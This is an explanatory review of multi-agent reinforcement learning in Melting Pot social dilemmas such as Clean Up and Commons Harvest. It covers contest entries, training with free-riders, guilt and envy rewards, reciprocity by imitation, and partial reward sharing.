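3. **Final evaluation.** The organisers tested agents from 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios, for 80 episodes each.

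In the final stage, 8 of the 23 teams beat the best 2022 baseline. The winning team, Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules and no learning.

In Clean Up, its agents first walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others become full-time eaters. An agent that hasn't reached the wall by then becomes an extra cleaner. A cleaner leaves to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one of the cleaners, three for the other). It returns to cleaning after 3 steps in the grass without seeing an apple.

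With three free-riders, these rules should produce two cleaners and two eaters if all four agents reach the wall in time. The bots have no reason to enter the river, so each cleaner normally sees only one other player there and keeps working until the dirt is gone. Identical copies of the program also take different jobs depending on where they stand, so there is no risk that a random draw leaves the group without a cleaner.

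The team monkey_king also wrote rules by hand and used a similar method. Its agents form a line in the first 30 steps and count their teammates. If there are four or more, one always cleans, one cleans when apples run short, and the rest eat. If a bot zaps an agent on its way to the line, that agent cleans when needed.

Lining up lets agents recognise their teammates because they all run the same code, so it would not help an agent that has to cooperate with well-meaning strangers. The agents' rules can also lead them to free-ride on a bot that is willing to clean. Trivedi and colleagues describe a Clean Up episode in which the focal agents lined up to recognise each other, started cleaning to trigger a reciprocating bot, and then left to eat while the bot worked.

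Other high-scoring teams used reinforcement learning, but changed the rewards so that agents would discover cleaning. MeltingTeam gave each agent the group's average reward plus a bonus for every polluted square it cleaned, set lower than the reward for an apple so that cleaning didn't become the goal. Tess-v1 rewarded recent cleaners whenever anybody ate an apple, so cleaning earned this reward only if a harvest followed. The reward is the same whether a teammate or a free-rider eats the apple, so an agent trained this way has no reason to stop cleaning when free-riders are present, but it also has no reason to guard the apples from them.

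It is harder to tell how well these agents withstood free-riders, because Trivedi and colleagues chart each team's average Clean Up return over all the hidden scenarios for the game, which mix free-riders with bots that clean. They also fitted a statistical model, but it estimates a single ability for each game, so it doesn't isolate performance against free-riders either. The eight submissions they analysed differed a good deal in Clean Up, with estimated abilities ranging from 1.28 to 2.22 on a scale that doesn't translate into apples.

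Hand-written rules clearly explain a large part of the winner's success. Trivedi and colleagues say the games are simple enough for people to understand, and that the winning team could watch its rules at work, find a weakness and fix it. They expect trained agents would have had more of an advantage in games with less obvious rules. But several learning entries also beat the best baseline, so hand-written rules can't explain all of the progress.

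Overfitting probably helped too. The final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than the organisers had expected. The 12 practice scenarios came from the final 51, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test. The top two teams won by doing very well in some games, though they did very badly in others.

The organisers saw another sign of overfitting in the bots' returns, which were often low when the focal agents scored well, especially with rule-based entries. In *Territory: Rooms*, for example, two focal agents removed the only bot and then divided the land between them. In Clean Up, low bot returns suggest exploitation if the bots are altruists, but if the bots are free-riders, they might mean that the agents kept them off the apples.

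### Free-riders as training partners

Some contest teams also changed who their agents practised with. One team, rookie, trained its agents to maximise their total reward, and found that having no competitors in training led to bad habits in Clean Up and *Allelopathic Harvest*. It added players that only collected food, including one selfish player in Clean Up, and reported better performance. Trivedi and colleagues don't give separate scores for agents trained with and without the selfish player, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The team also penalised agents for loitering in empty orchards and beside clean water, which may account for some of the improvement.

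MeltingTeam was less successful. It put bots from the public scenarios into training and saw no significant improvement, although technical problems had slowed the training. It also tried using a different scenario in each episode, but the rewards varied so much between scenarios that learning became unstable, and the team ran out of time to fix this.

In another approach, MeltingTeam gave each agent a random persona at the start of an episode. A prosocial persona earned more when the group's average reward rose, and an antisocial one earned more when it fell. The same agents could play both cooperators and troublemakers, which provided varied partners without training separate agents for each role. However, an antisocial agent gains from ruining the orchard, while a free-rider benefits when others keep it thriving.

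The best argument for varied partners comes from *Allelopathic Harvest*. Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for planting red berries and for zapping players that planted other colours. After some self-play, nobody planted other colours, and the agents forgot that zapping was worthwhile. In response, the team filled eight of the sixteen places, and later twelve, with players that acted at random. The same kind of forgetting could leave Clean Up agents unprepared for free-riders, but this is one team's observation about a different game, with random players instead of committed free-riders.

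Exposure to free-riders can't be enough by itself, since an exploiter meets them in every episode and still doesn't learn to clean. It is more likely to help agents that already have a reason to cooperate. The training also has to include episodes without free-riders, or the agents may learn to treat everyone as a free-rider. A fair test needs free-riders that were trained separately from the ones the agents practiced with, because the agents may have learned only those bots' habits.

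### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues left the partners alone and changed the rewards instead. They adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. At each step, agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N−1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N−1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the other players. Each e is a running total of a player's recent rewards, in which older rewards count progressively less. The α term penalizes the agent for being behind others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

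Guilt helped in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group harvested well. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this makes more apples grow for the others. Envy didn't help, because punishing a player doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

The opposite held in the commons game, where guilt helped only a little but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. The envious agent fined the others, and each fine took 1 point from it and 50 from the player it hit. Suppose the envious agent has a running total of 0 and the other four have 10 each. With the researchers' preferred value of α = 5, its envy penalty is (5/4) × 40 = 50 per step. If it fines one of them, its own total drops to −1 and the gap to each of the other three grows to 11, but its penalty falls to (5/4) × 33, or about 41. That immediate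 reduction of about 9 more than makes up for the point it lost.

In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal. Over-harvesting does its damage much later, so an agent finds it hard to connect the damage to the harvesting. The envy signal penalises an agent while the greedy player is still eating, and prompts the agent to shoot that player then.

The mixed groups in the commons game are the closest Hughes and colleagues came to a free-rider test, because the other four agents were purely self-interested. But those four were still learning, and the fines worked by deterring them, as in the learned sanctioning that Vinitsky and colleagues studied. The fines also consumed a very large part of the group's earnings. Fines can't deter a bot with a fixed policy, and a zap in Melting Pot doesn't fine anybody, so the envious agent would have to rely on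 removing the bot from the game.

Guilt works even less well against free-riders. If one agent in a seven-player game has a running total of 10 and the other six, who are cleaning, have 2 each, its guilt is (β/6) × 48, or 8β. If three of the cleaners are replaced by free-riders that also have 10, the agent is no longer ahead of those three, so its guilt falls to 4β just when its help cleaning the river is needed more. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents had to make up a large part of the group to succeed, and described these agents as "quite exploitable".

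The experiments did not test either kind of agent against free-riders held back for testing. Doing so in Melting Pot would also require changing the agents, because in these experiments they could see every player's running total. A Melting Pot agent sees only the squares around it and would have to judge who was ahead from what it saw there.

### Reciprocity by imitation

An agent could avoid exploitation by cooperating only as much as others do. Tit-for-tat does this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to apply in a game like Clean Up, where cooperating takes a long series of actions and moves aren't labeled as cooperation or defection.

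Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. An *innovator* learns from its own apples alone. An *imitator* also gets an extra reward for matching how well the innovator treats others:

extra reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N stands for *niceness*, a measure of how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed another player. The researchers either wrote the measure by hand for each game or trained a network to estimate it. The network compares the reward the imitator can expect before and after each of the innovator's actions. An action that raises this expected reward counts as nice. Older actions count for less, so an imitator eventually forgives harmful ones.

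An imitator can match the innovator's niceness without copying its moves. For example, when the innovator cleans, the imitator can respond by cleaning somewhere else. The researchers found that copying the innovator's moves without matching its niceness did not produce cooperation.

Eccles and colleagues tested groups of five, made up of one innovator and four imitators, in versions of both games. The imitators led the group to better outcomes because they soon copied any selfish behaviour by the innovator, which reduced the innovator's own harvest. When training continued without the imitators, the innovators went back to free-riding. The researchers also measured how well each agent's behaviour predicted the others', and found that the strongest influence was that of the innovator on the imitators.

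This is good evidence that reciprocity can make a learning free-rider cooperate. But reciprocity could do serious damage when the free-rider is a bot that doesn't learn, because an imitator that matches a player that never cleans will tend to stop cleaning too. If four imitators do this, there will be no apples for anyone.

Agents that match the group's average would still gradually stop cleaning if some players never clean. Suppose each of the four focal agents aims to clean as much as the other six players do on average. If its three teammates each remove 40 units of pollution and the three bots remove none, the average is 20. When all four agents cut back to 20, the average falls to 10, then 5, and continues towards zero. Reciprocity needs some limit to survive committed free-riders. For example, an agent could match only players that have sometimes cleaned, or keep cleaning as long as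 it gets more apples than it would from a dirty river.

### Sharing part of the reward

Full prosocial training makes cooperation worthwhile but leaves agents with little reason to look after themselves. Agents can instead keep a fraction s of their rewards and share the rest. Willis and colleagues call the highest s that still supports full cooperation the game's *self-interest level*.

The researchers deliberately started with selfish agents, training them only on their own rewards and adding players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four sustained the apple supply, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. The researchers then increased reward sharing in stages, retraining the agents at each stage. Agents that start out selfish and learn to cooperate are better evidence that cooperation is advantageous than agents that cooperated from the start.

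The table gives the group's average total harvest in 2,000-step episodes for values near the threshold.

| Fraction kept (s) | Value of own apple relative to another player's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | 4,313 |

The researchers took the highest s whose harvest was not statistically worse than the best. This put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Clean Up therefore seems to need slightly more sharing, but the evidence is weak because the researchers rejected s = 0.29 there based on five training runs, with a p-value of 0.06 and a lenient cut-off of 0.1.

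Partial sharing may also be easier to learn from than full sharing. In a separate check, the researchers started with agents that had only played alone. In both games, those trained at the self-interest level did best, ahead of those that shared everything equally. Even so, seven agents together in Commons Harvest never matched what one agent could harvest alone. Willis and colleagues point out that a fully sharing group would therefore do better if six members stayed out of the way and only the seventh harvested.

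All of those results come from groups without free-riders. But the researchers also mixed cooperators and defectors that had trained in separate groups, which is close to the test needed here. In Commons Harvest, the defectors usually ate the last apple in a patch. The total harvest rose with each added cooperator, so restraint helped the group no matter how many defectors it contained. An agent would still have earned more as a defector in every mixture. The totals include the defectors' apples and don't show whether the cooperators changed their behaviour around defectors.

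Training with free-riders would raise the amount of sharing that agents need in order to cooperate. Suppose an agent leaves an apple on the tree, and the other six players eat W more apples as a result, split equally among them. If the agent values its own apple k times as much as another player's, it gains by leaving the apple when W is greater than k. At the self-interest level for Commons Harvest, k is 2.5. If three of the six are bots that share nothing, the agent gets a return on only half of the extra apples, so W has to be greater than 5. Agents that had learned to cooperate at that level could therefore learn to over-harvest again if they kept training with bots.

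Sharing rewards equally with everyone in training, so that the bots' apples count too, would make the agents too willing to leave apples. An agent would leave an apple whenever W is greater than 1, even if most of the benefit goes to the bots. If the four focal agents share equally among themselves and ignore what the bots eat, the threshold is 2. Above that threshold, leaving the apple also raises Melting Pot's score, because the three teammates eat half of the extra apples, which is more than the one apple the group gave up.
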